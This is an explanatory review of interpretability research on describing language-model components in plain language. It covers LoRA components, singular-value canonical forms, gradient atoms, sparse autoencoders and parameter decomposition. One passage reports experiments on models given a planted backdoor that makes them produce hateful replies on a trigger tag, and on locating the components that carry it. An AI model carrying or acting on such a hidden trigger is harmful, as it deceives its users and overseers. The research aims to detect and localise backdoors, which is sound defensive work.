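# Describing learned components of language models in natural language and validating the descriptions

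## Components, descriptions and what a description claims

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so nobody knows in advance what any of them does. Interpretability research tries to find out. One line of this research splits what a model has learned into components small enough to study individually, and describes each one in a sentence or two of ordinary language. A component is a piece of a model, or of a change to a model, that some method isolates and treats as one unit. Its description states when the component is active, what it does, or both.

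These descriptions have practical uses. Developers often adapt an existing model by training it further. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that the data for this further training is often unpublished or too large to go through. Anyone worried about a hidden behaviour in the adapted model then has to examine the model itself.

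### From text to probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities form its predictive distribution. To generate text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs again. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training texts.

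Just before the probabilities come the logits, one score per token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit cancels out. In a toy vocabulary of two tokens, "house" and "Haus", equal logits give each token a probability of 0.5. Adding 1.39 to the logit of "Haus" raises its probability to 0.8, because exp(1.39) is about 4, which makes the odds four to one.

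To measure how far a prediction has moved, researchers mostly use the KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Let P be the shifted prediction (0.8 for "Haus", 0.2 for "house") and Q the even one. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it is never negative. It depends on the order of the distributions, so swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.223. It would also be 0.193 if the model had shifted to 0.8 for "house" instead, so the value doesn't show which word became more likely.

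KL divergence is therefore a poor test of what a component does but a good way to set how strongly to intervene on it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares texts that a model writes under steering, which means adding or strengthening a component while the model runs. The paper sets the steering strength by fixing the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, so that each component disturbs the model by a similar amount.

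### Activations, weights and low-rank changes

The model's layers sit between the incoming tokens and the logits. At each layer and each token, the model computes an activation, which is a vector of numbers. Much of the computation consists of multiplying an activation x by a weight matrix W, applying a simple nonlinear function and passing the result on. After training, the weights are the same for every text and only the activations change. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final activation into logits. Researchers also use a shortcut called the logit lens, in which they apply the unembedding directly to a component's output vector to get a quick list of the tokens whose logits the component raises.

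A component can be a single neuron, which is one coordinate of a vector inside a layer. But one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is then a component, usually called a "feature".

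Components can also come from a change to the weights. Finetuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of texts. It turns a weight matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, and ΔW is the weight difference. In full finetuning ΔW has as many free numbers as W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, cut this down by forcing the difference to be a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than either d or k. For an input x the layer now computes

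h = W₀x + BAx

The finetuned weight matrix is W₀ + BA, in practice with a constant scaling factor on BA. W₀ stays frozen and training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when finetuning begins. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two for BA could be enough even in GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. A rank-one change to a square matrix of that size takes 24,576 numbers instead of about 151 million.

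Rank one is attractive for description because it reduces a component's activity to one number per token. When r = 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. The product Ax is then the dot product a·x, which is one number, and the layer adds b multiplied by that number to its output. On any text, the component can only add some amount of the same vector b, or subtract it when a·x is negative. A researcher can print the number above each token and sort tokens by it. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses 448 rank-one components in a 32-billion-parameter model, which gives 448 numbers per token.

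At ranks above one, the product BA does not single out any one column as "the" component. Inserting an invertible r × r matrix and its inverse between B and A leaves BA unchanged but generally changes the individual columns of B and rows of A. At rank one, only the scale and sign can vary. Doubling a and halving b, or flipping the sign of both, leaves the model's behavior the same. "Strongly active" therefore means little until somebody fixes the scale, and "active" should come with a sign.

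### Three claims in one label

The label "German text" on a rank-one component might mean that the component is active on German text (detection), that it raises the probability of German words (promotion), or that removing it makes the model's German worse (dependence). Readers tend to assume all three, but each can be true without the others.

Detection is the most modest of the three claims, but it is often wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) defines it as activity on all the inputs that the description covers and on no others. For example, a neuron labeled "years between 2000 and 2003" should respond to "2001" but not to "pizza". The paper tested 300 neuron labels chosen from the best-scoring ones in an earlier project. When a label predicted activity, the neuron was active 64% of the time, and the labels covered only half of the cases in which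 the neurons were active.

A description can also be right but unimportant. The German component could fire perfectly while its vector b points in a direction to which no later layer responds. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They searched Pythia 70M, a small language model with saved copies from throughout its training, for neurons that tell German from English. At some point in training, 229 neurons did so well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 0.85). They ablated each one by holding it at its average value on English text, and most of these ablations had no noticeable effect on how well the model predicted either language.

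Neuron 669 in layer 3 is the exception among the 229. By the 13th saved copy, it separated the two languages with an F1 score of 0.9. Ablating it raised the model's prediction error on German by just 0.4% at copy 20, but by over 10% at copy 100. "Active on German text" would have been a fair description at both points, but the claim that the model depends on the neuron went from nearly false to true as the rest of the model came to use it.

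A component can also promote something it doesn't detect. For example, a component could fire on English travel writing about Berlin and make German nouns more likely there. It would never fire on German text, and removing it would leave the model's German intact because other components produce German. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, report similar cases from sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, Google's open model. They scored each feature on whether it fires on the tokens at the top of its logit lens and whether strengthening it makes the model more likely to produce those tokens. One feature, with various spellings of "hair" at the top of its list, scored 0 for firing and 0.81 for promotion. Under well-chosen steering with this feature, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Another feature fired reliably on the word "primary" (0.82)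 but barely promoted it. Strengthening that feature a lot made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text.

In their samples, features rarely scored high on both measures. Features in early layers mostly matched the words they fired on, and features in late layers mostly matched the words they promoted. Some of this split comes from how the scores work. A feature that fires on "her long blonde" and promotes "hair" gets an input score of zero, even though the two are related. Still, a describer who sees only the texts on which a feature fires has to guess the word it promotes, and may guess wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on sentences about business and competition and promotes the idea of war. The describer needs both facts to see that the feature is about phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

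An ablation can show that a model depends on a component to process German without showing that the component is specific to German. Suppose a component is active on every token in every language and carries information about the previous word. Removing it would severely damage the model's performance on German, English and Python. A researcher who measured only German would see a large effect and might describe the component as "German text". Quirke and colleagues measured both German and English, which is part of why their result is convincing.

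Redundancy causes the opposite problem. A component may detect German and promote German words, yet ablating it may do no harm because a second component does the same job. The ablation correctly shows that the model doesn't depend on the first component, but it gives little evidence of what that component was doing.

All three claims hold for neuron 669 in the fully trained Pythia model, but the description "raises the probability of German words" covers two mechanisms. The neuron directly boosts tokens that are frequent in German and has little direct effect on those frequent in English. It also acts through later neurons, which complete common German three-token sequences only when neuron 669 is active. A description of only the direct boost would be true but would omit much of what the neuron does.

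### From labelling neurons to describing weights

Researchers had long tested neurons against fixed lists of properties, such as parts of speech. In 2023 they began to let a language model write the description freely. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts about 1,700 labels that scored 0.8 or more on the project's own scale, where 1 is perfect. The vast majority scored poorly. In the same month, in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) described a similar pipeline for anything that turns a text into a number, whether a part of a model or a spot in a brain scan.

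Both teams said that they aimed to describe what a component detects. Singh and colleagues note that their method covers only the inputs that produce the largest responses. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did their work, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences, and the description "active on full stops" fits both.

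In their November 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf trace a path from neurons to sparse autoencoder features to circuits, which are groups of parts working together. They use "component" only for native parts such as neurons and call the learned ones "abstractions", though a wider sense of "component" that covers both is more convenient when the same tests apply to either. They sort the ways of checking a description into five families and conclude that most automated measures remain correlational. These measures show that a description correlates with a component's activity, but not whether it captures the component's effect.

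Most of that work described activations, but during 2025 and 2026 some groups turned to the weights. Goel and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a finetuned model answer questions, in words, about how its weights differ from the original model's. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small model's weight matrices into rank-one pieces using what they call adversarial parameter decomposition. They argue that activation methods replace the network's computation with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to trace a finding back to the parameters or to know which parameters to edit. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) builds on the same rank-one form. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab found that frontier models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, can interpret and modify a model's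 raw weights when given them as plain text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported on the paper in early November 2026 and got one of its examples to work with a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

### The order of work

The work follows the same four steps wherever the components come from. First, a researcher obtains the components, and the method of splitting the model determines what there is to describe. Second, the researcher sets out assumptions about the model's predictive distribution, a step that is easy to skip. The 1.39-logit increase that raised the probability of "Haus" from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise it only from 0.001 to about 0.004 in a context where the word was already unlikely, so "raises the probability of German words" has a definite meaning only once the contexts and the scale are specified. Third, someone writes the description, and today the writer is usually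 another language model. Fourth, the researcher tests the description on evidence the describer has not seen, because almost any fluent description will fit the few texts it was based on.

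## Obtaining components by low-rank finetuning

Full finetuning changes nearly every weight in a model slightly, so the weight difference contains billions of numbers with no obvious unit to describe. Researchers can avoid this by restricting the change before training. If a model finetuned with very low-rank LoRA still acquires the new behaviour, everything it learned during finetuning is contained in a small set of vectors, at locations in the network that the researcher chose.

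A low-rank LoRA often has enough capacity for finetuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues this for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers. If each attempt yields about one bit (right or wrong), 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-one LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. In the experiments, rank-one LoRAs reached the same peak accuracy as full finetuning on such tasks. Finetuning on written text supplies far more information, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and low-rank LoRAs fall behind full finetuning once the data exceeds their capacity.

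### A rank-one LoRA as a measuring instrument

The most thorough attempt to interpret such a LoRA is *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. The researchers finetuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Each of Qwen's 64 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. The LoRA added a rank-one change to each of the four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in every layer, giving 256 attention components and 192 MLP components. It has less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model.

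The researchers compared the result with a full finetune on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one LoRA | Full finetune | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The rank-one LoRA trailed the full finetune by three answers out of 30 on AIME and by two out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. With so few problems, the recovery percentages on these benchmarks are rough, but the LoRA clearly captured most of the improvement.

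To interpret a component, the researchers recorded its activation a·x at every token of the training texts and gave GPT-5-mini the 64 contexts with the strongest activations. GPT-5-mini wrote an explanation of at most ten words and graded the component as having one clear meaning, as broad but consistent, or as mixed. For comparison, the researchers did the same for the first 60 neurons of each MLP layer in the original model. The LoRA components had a clear meaning about as often as the neurons did, but the components responded more often to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and turns in an argument. One component activates on the word "Wait", and another on the numbers that mark positions in molecule names.

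Still, only 22% of the components earned the top grade. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) give a plausible reason in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. A component's single direction has to do everything the finetune needs from its matrix, so it serves several functions.

To fix this, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together. It represents each token's activations as a combination of about 16 features out of 3,584, of which roughly 2,000 were in use. GPT-5-mini gave 62% of these features the top grade and called another 22% broad but consistent. Some are very specific. One fires on "Hmm" in passages of hesitation, another on "is" where it means "equals" in a definition, and a third on the parts of the formula for the volume of a sphere.

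Although these features are clearer, each is a pattern across many components, often in different layers, so it no longer corresponds to one piece of the weight change that a researcher could delete. The grades also deserve some caution because the same model wrote and graded each explanation using the same 64 examples. A high grade means that a component's strongest examples look alike, but its weaker activations could still lack a clear pattern.

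The team also set components to zero and measured the KL divergence from the intact LoRA's predictions. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most. MLP components mattered more than attention components, and those on the "gate" matrix, which controls how much of the MLP's other input gets through, had the largest average effect. Removing all the attention components lowered the benchmark scores but left them above the original model's. Removing the MLP components made the model do badly on every benchmark, and worse than the original on one.

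The gates are important but awkward to describe, because the logit lens doesn't apply to them directly. Masiak and colleagues point out that only the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix write directly into the running sum that the layers pass along. Components on the other five matrices, including the gates, act through the model's frozen attention or MLP computation, so the logit lens applies directly to only 128 of the 448 components. The researchers also tried steering, but they had to push directions to more than 50 times their normal activation before they saw a noticeable effect, and by then the model mostly kept writing "Wait" and backtracking. They called the result inconclusive. They therefore have decent evidence about what many components detect, but little evidence about what each one promotes.

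### Why directions above rank one have no fixed meaning

Giving each matrix more than one direction does not by itself separate the jobs, because above rank one the weight change no longer determines the directions. Different factorisations give the same change: BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R.

Take a toy LoRA of rank two. Its first component responds to German text through a₁ and promotes German words through b₁. Its second responds to legal text through a₂ and promotes formal phrasing through b₂. Let R have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then R⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the weight change becomes

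b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ = b₁(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)a₂

Suppose an English contract gives activations of 0 and 2 in the original version and −2 and 2 in the new one. In the new version, the second component promotes German words as well as formal phrasing on every legal text, and the first component cancels the promotion of German words whenever the text is in English. The total is 2b₂ in both versions, so the model behaves identically. But a careful describer would write different descriptions for the two versions, and both sets would be accurate.

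Ablation can't settle which version is right. On the English contract, deleting the second component of the original version leaves a LoRA that adds nothing to the model. Deleting the second component of the new version leaves one that adds −2b₁, which makes German words less likely. Both are valid experiments on the same LoRA, but they test different ways of splitting it into components. The training loss depends only on the product BA, so it gives no reason to prefer either split.

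### Fixing the directions

One solution is to agree on a standard factorisation. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, use the singular value decomposition, which writes the weight change as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The output directions u are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the input directions v. The singular values σ, ordered from largest to smallest, give the strength of each term. All factorisations of the same ΔW lead to the same decomposition, apart from the signs of the directions and the choice of directions for equal singular values.

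Computing this on the full matrix would be slow, so W2T works from the two thin matrices:

1. A QR decomposition splits B into Q_B R_B, where Q_B has perpendicular columns of length one and R_B is a small r × r matrix. The same step splits Aᵀ into Q_A R_A.
2. The product M = R_B R_Aᵀ is only r × r, yet it contains all the singular values of ΔW.
3. The singular value decomposition of M gives ÛΣV̂ᵀ. Multiplying back, U = Q_BÛ and V = Q_AV̂ are the directions for the full matrix.

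In the toy LoRA, suppose that b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and equally long, and that a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, with a₁ twice as long as a₂. The procedure then recovers the German and legal components from either version. If a₁ and a₂ are equally long, the singular values are equal and every rotation of the pair is equally valid. If the German and legal detectors overlap, the procedure can't recover them, because the directions it returns are always perpendicular. A canonical form makes two researchers' components agree, but it can't guarantee that the model uses those components, because a network need not use perpendicular directions for unrelated functions.

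Han and colleagues had a different use in mind. They fed the canonical components to a second network, which had to work out facts about a LoRA from its weights alone. For LoRAs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it predicted accuracy on a science quiz to within 0.32 percentage points on average, against 1.29 for a simple network that read the raw factors. It did much worse at telling which emotions a LoRA's training texts expressed, with an F1 score averaged over emotions of 5.7%. These tests concern whole LoRAs, so they leave open whether any single canonical component has a meaning of its own. (Later work trains models to describe LoRA weights in sentences.)

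Learned-Basis LoRA instead fixes the space of output directions during training. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) first train an ordinary LoRA for a while. They then compute a perpendicular basis U for the columns of B, rewrite B as UC, freeze U and continue training C and A. This switch doesn't change the model's accuracy. Two 3-billion-parameter models did at least as well on maths benchmarks when training continued with only two or four of these directions per matrix as when it continued with eight. Removing one direction from the Qwen model lowered its score on grade-school maths problems by 14 points, but removing the most important direction from the Llama model lowered its score by less than one point.

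This is decent evidence that a LoRA's effect is concentrated in few directions, though one of the controls is weaker than it looks. Projecting the Qwen model's LoRA onto a random basis removed the gain in maths, but that projection kept only 0.6% of the LoRA's squared size, so the gain was almost bound to disappear. More importantly for descriptions, tests with rotated bases gave mixed results. Sato and colleagues conclude that the concentration is stable but that no one set of coordinates inside the learned space is privileged. They don't describe the components in natural language.

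Masiak and colleagues change the architecture so that the freedom mostly disappears. Their TopKLoRA computes

ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

where α/r is a constant. ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest of the rest. Mixing two components now changes which ones pass the filter, so the model itself would change. The only remaining freedom is to reorder the components or to rescale all of them by the same positive factor.

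They tested this on models with a planted backdoor that made them give a hateful reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger tag. For each model they looked for a necessary and sufficient set of components, meaning that deleting the set stopped the backdoor on every test prompt and keeping only that set preserved it. With LoRAs on nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, the set contained 7.4% of the components under TopKLoRA and 69.4% under ordinary LoRA. Deleting a random set of the same size left the backdoor working under TopKLoRA but disabled it under ordinary LoRA, so the set found under ordinary LoRA was hardly specific to the backdoor.

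Even 7.4% is about 300 components, and Masiak and colleagues didn't interpret them individually. Such a set also isn't unique. In a further experiment, they trained only certain components on the backdoor examples, so they knew where the behaviour had to be. Keeping all of those components and removing the rest of the LoRA reproduced the backdoor in only two of eleven models, although keeping smaller selections of them worked in all eleven. Some of those components suppressed the backdoor when the rest of the LoRA was removed. The claim "this component implements the backdoor" can therefore be true relative to one sufficient set even though another set would work just as well.

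### Components from training gradients

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looks for components in the weight gradients that training examples produce. The model was Gemma 3 4B with a rank-eight LoRA, finetuned on 5,000 instructions and responses.

The method first computes the gradient of the loss for each example, gᵢ = ∇L(θ; xᵢ). The gradient contains 2.2 million numbers, one for each trainable weight, which give the weight's effect on the model's error on that example. Examples that need similar computations tend to have similar gradients.

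The raw gradients are uneven because a tiny change in the weights alters the loss much more in some directions than in others. Rosser corrects for this with EKFAC, an approximation to the curvature of the loss. For each of the LoRA's 136 small matrices, he keeps the 50 leading directions of the curvature and divides the gradient along each one by the square root of its curvature. This leaves 6,800 numbers per example.

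Next comes the sparse decomposition. After scaling every gradient to length one, a dictionary-learning algorithm finds 500 directions dⱼ, the "atoms", such that

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼdⱼ

with most of the coefficients αᵢⱼ equal to zero. The penalty on non-zero coefficients matters a lot. At 0.01, a typical atom covered 2,500 examples and blended unrelated patterns. At 0.1 it covered about 100, and at 1.0 every coefficient went to zero.

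Each atom then gets a coherence score, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its n top examples (here 20):

coherence(j) = (1 / n(n−1)) Σ cos(g_a, g_b), summed over all pairs a ≠ b

A score of 1 would mean that all the examples push the weights in the same direction, and a score near 0 would mean that they have little in common. Because the gradients are taken with respect to A and B separately, the score depends on the factorisation that training happened to reach.

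Only five atoms scored above 0.5: short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction (0.672), yes/no classification (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting into several categories (0.614). Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5. Rosser regards most of the remaining 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures. The good atoms group examples by kind of task and hardly at all by subject. Three atoms cover grammar correction and five cover code generation, so one behaviour can be spread over several atoms.

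In the last step, Rosser converts an atom back into a full weight change vⱼ and adds or subtracts a multiple of it. He did this for five atoms, with five strengths in both directions. He then used text patterns to count how often the model showed the behaviour on 100 questions, roughly 60 of which invited it.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
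| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is the strongest result, since merely damaging the model wouldn't make it write tidy bulleted lists. The decreases are weaker evidence, because a weight change that merely breaks the model can also stop it from answering "yes" or "no", and Rosser notes that the yes/no atom made the model incoherent at high strength. Each figure in the table is also the best result from ten settings. The bulleted-list atom has one of the lowest coherence scores of the five, so coherence is a poor guide to how well an atom controls the model's behavior.

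A description of an atom makes a narrower claim than a description of a LoRA component. Describing an atom as "bulleted lists" means that certain training examples push the weights in the atom's direction and that pushing further produces more bullets. It doesn't mean that the atom detects bulleted lists, because an atom has no activation on a token. Rosser takes the gradients after finetuning is finished, so the atoms show how the examples would still move the model. They don't add up to the weight difference that finetuning produced.

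### Whether a small finetune learns the same thing

Someone who wants to explain a full finetune could train a rank-one LoRA on the same data and describe that instead, but the LoRA may reach similar scores by changing the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after finetuning. LoRA introduced strong new singular vectors, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the original ones. Full finetuning almost never introduced any among the ten strongest vectors, even when both methods reached the same accuracy. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256 and were absent at rank 2,048.

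When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the intruder dimensions, the models recovered much of their ability to predict ordinary text and lost very little performance on the new task. So part of what a LoRA component does may be a side effect of using LoRA. An accurate description of that part could still be wrong about the full finetune.

Thinking Machines' results don't remove the worry, since they concern performance. In larger reinforcement-learning runs, LoRA and full finetuning both led models to backtrack and check their own work. This is encouraging, but similar behaviour can come from different weights. The 73–90% recovery on Qwen has the same limitation. Describing a LoRA's components is safest when the LoRA is the model of interest. For an existing full finetune, training a new LoRA is a way to generate hypotheses, but splitting the finetune's own weights is more direct.

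Another shortcut is to interpret a LoRA with sparse autoencoders already trained on the original model. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) subtracted the activations of Gemma 2 9B from those of the same model with a LoRA, and passed the differences through Google's published autoencoders. The relative error was above 1.0 at every layer and rank tested, which is worse than always predicting zero. New autoencoders trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on held-out texts, an improvement of 46% to 86%.

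Prasanth K takes this as a sign that LoRAs create features missing from the original dictionary. That may be right, but the test isn't enough to show it, because the published autoencoders are made for whole activations and would probably handle any difference between two activations badly. Comparing the two dictionaries directly doesn't help much either. The best match for a new feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.07, which is about what you would get for the best match between a random direction and 16,384 others in a space of this size. Labels from the original model's autoencoder may still miss much of what a LoRA adds.

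### Adapting the model to fit its components

LoRA can also be used with components obtained by another method, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly, so replacing the activation with the autoencoder's version makes the model's predictions worse. The increase in loss indicates how much the features leave out. Most researchers try to reduce it by improving the autoencoder. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead freeze the autoencoder and use LoRA to finetune the model to work better with it.

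The method inserts the autoencoder after one layer and trains a LoRA to minimise the KL divergence between the predictions with the autoencoder in place and the original model's predictions. On Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap caused by inserting the autoencoder. A LoRA on only the next layer reduced the gap by 88% as much as LoRAs on all later layers. Predictions improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens.

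Finetuning improved predictions but not feature descriptions. On a standard test in which a language model labels features and scores the labels, the score was 0.832 before finetuning and 0.830 after. Steering improved modestly for three of the four features tested and only slightly for the fourth.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes the model that researchers set out to explain, which won't be acceptable for every purpose. In the experiments that closed 30% to 55% of the gap, they adapted only the layers after the autoencoder. A feature therefore fires on exactly the same tokens as before, so a description of what it detects still applies to the original model. But the feature affects the output through the altered layers, so a description of what it promotes needs to be tested again on the original model.

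## Splitting a trained model's weights into components

Most models were not trained with a rank-one bottleneck, so describing their components requires splitting the trained weights. Singular value decomposition can do this, but only with perpendicular directions. Bushnaq and colleagues instead choose the pieces based on what is needed for the model's predictions. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), aims for a split in which as few pieces as possible are needed on each token, and removing any of the others leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

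### Pieces, importance and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix W of the trained model as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

Each piece works like a rank-one LoRA, with V as the input vector a and U as the output vector b. The remainder Δ is what the pieces don't cover. C can be larger than the rank of the matrix, because networks can apparently fit more functions into a matrix than it has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces "subcomponents" and use "component" for groups of them, which may span several matrices. But they rarely used the groups, and they labeled individual pieces, so each piece is a component for the purpose of description.

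Every component has a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token. If g is 0, removing all or part of the component at that token should leave the model's output unchanged, and if g is 1, the component has to stay. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs of the model, so a second network learns to predict it from the model's activations. In the main experiment, the second network was an eight-layer transformer. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being split into components. It also reads the whole text, including the tokens after the one it is scoring.

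During training, VPD runs the model with each component multiplied by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

The number r can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, while a component with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model must also work without it. Ideally, the masked model would make the same predictions as the original for every choice of the r values.

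### Why every combination has to be removable

A simpler check, which deletes all the unimportant components at once and tests whether the output stays the same, can miss important components that cancel each other. Suppose that, on some token, component A raises the logit of "Haus" by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Deleting both changes nothing, so they could both count as unimportant under the simpler check. Deleting only A lowers the logit by 3. In the toy vocabulary of "house" and "Haus" with equal logits, that reduces the probability of "Haus" from 0.5 to about 0.05. Under VPD's stricter rule, both components are important on this token.

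Without the stricter rule, a decomposition could consist of parts that have nothing to do with the network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training text gets its own made-up low-rank component. That component reproduces the model's output on the text by itself, and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One last component makes the total equal the original weights. Deleting everything unimportant then gives perfect predictions with a single component per text, and each component would be easy to label. But this decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. It fails the stricter rule because leaving some of the other texts' components switched on would ruin the prediction.

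The rule also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, the model should still produce the right output on both texts when it runs with the two sets together.

There are too many combinations of components to test them all, and random samples can miss the most damaging ones. If 50 of 100 unimportant components each raise a certain logit by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1, their effects mostly cancel under random masks, and the logit typically moves by about 0.3. A mask that keeps all the raising components and deletes all the lowering ones moves it by 5. VPD therefore trains on both random masks and masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

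An adversary can be too strong, though. Those small effects might be harmless interference between functions that the model isn't using on this text, and a decomposition that leaves them out might still be good. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same r for a given component on every text in the batch. The adversary can't tailor its masks to the noise in one text, so it has to find flaws that recur across texts.

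### The five losses

Let f(x; W) be the original model's predictions on a text x and f(x; W′) the masked model's. For each component c, let s_c be the sum of gᵖ over all the tokens in a batch of B texts with T tokens each. N is the number of weights being split. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | D(f(x; W) ‖ f(x; W′)), with random r | 0.5 |
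| Adversarial reconstruction | the same divergence, with r chosen to make it as large as possible | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | (1/BT) Σ s_c, over all components | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | (1/BT) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c), over all components | 0.0001 |
| Size of the remainder | (1/N) Σ Δᵢⱼ², over all matrix entries | 10,000,000 |

D is the KL divergence. The two reconstruction losses alone would allow a useless solution in which every component is important everywhere. The importance loss prevents this by penalizing each component that is needed. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the needed components.

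The frequency loss discourages components that do two jobs. Suppose a component is fully important on eight tokens, four for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the importance loss unchanged, because the total importance is still eight. But the frequency loss (before dividing by BT) falls from 8 × log₂9 = 25.4 for the single component to 2 × 4 × log₂5 = 18.6 for the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss after seeing signs of the problem in some decompositions, where a component seemed to have one role when its activation was strongly positive and an unrelated role when it was strongly negative. A describer who ignored the sign would have mixed the two roles.

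### Two earlier versions

VPD is the third version of this idea. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component is a full set of the model's weights, so 100 components need 100 times the model's memory. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, then runs the model with only the top k. Its three losses train the components to sum to the original weights, the top k to reproduce the original output, and each component to have low rank. APD found the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but it was very sensitive to its settings, including k, and for a real model the right value of k isn't known in advance.

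In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the earlier method's full sets of weights with rank-one pieces, and its gradients and top-k rule with learned importances and random masks. SPD needed less compute and was more stable, but they too tried it only on toy networks.

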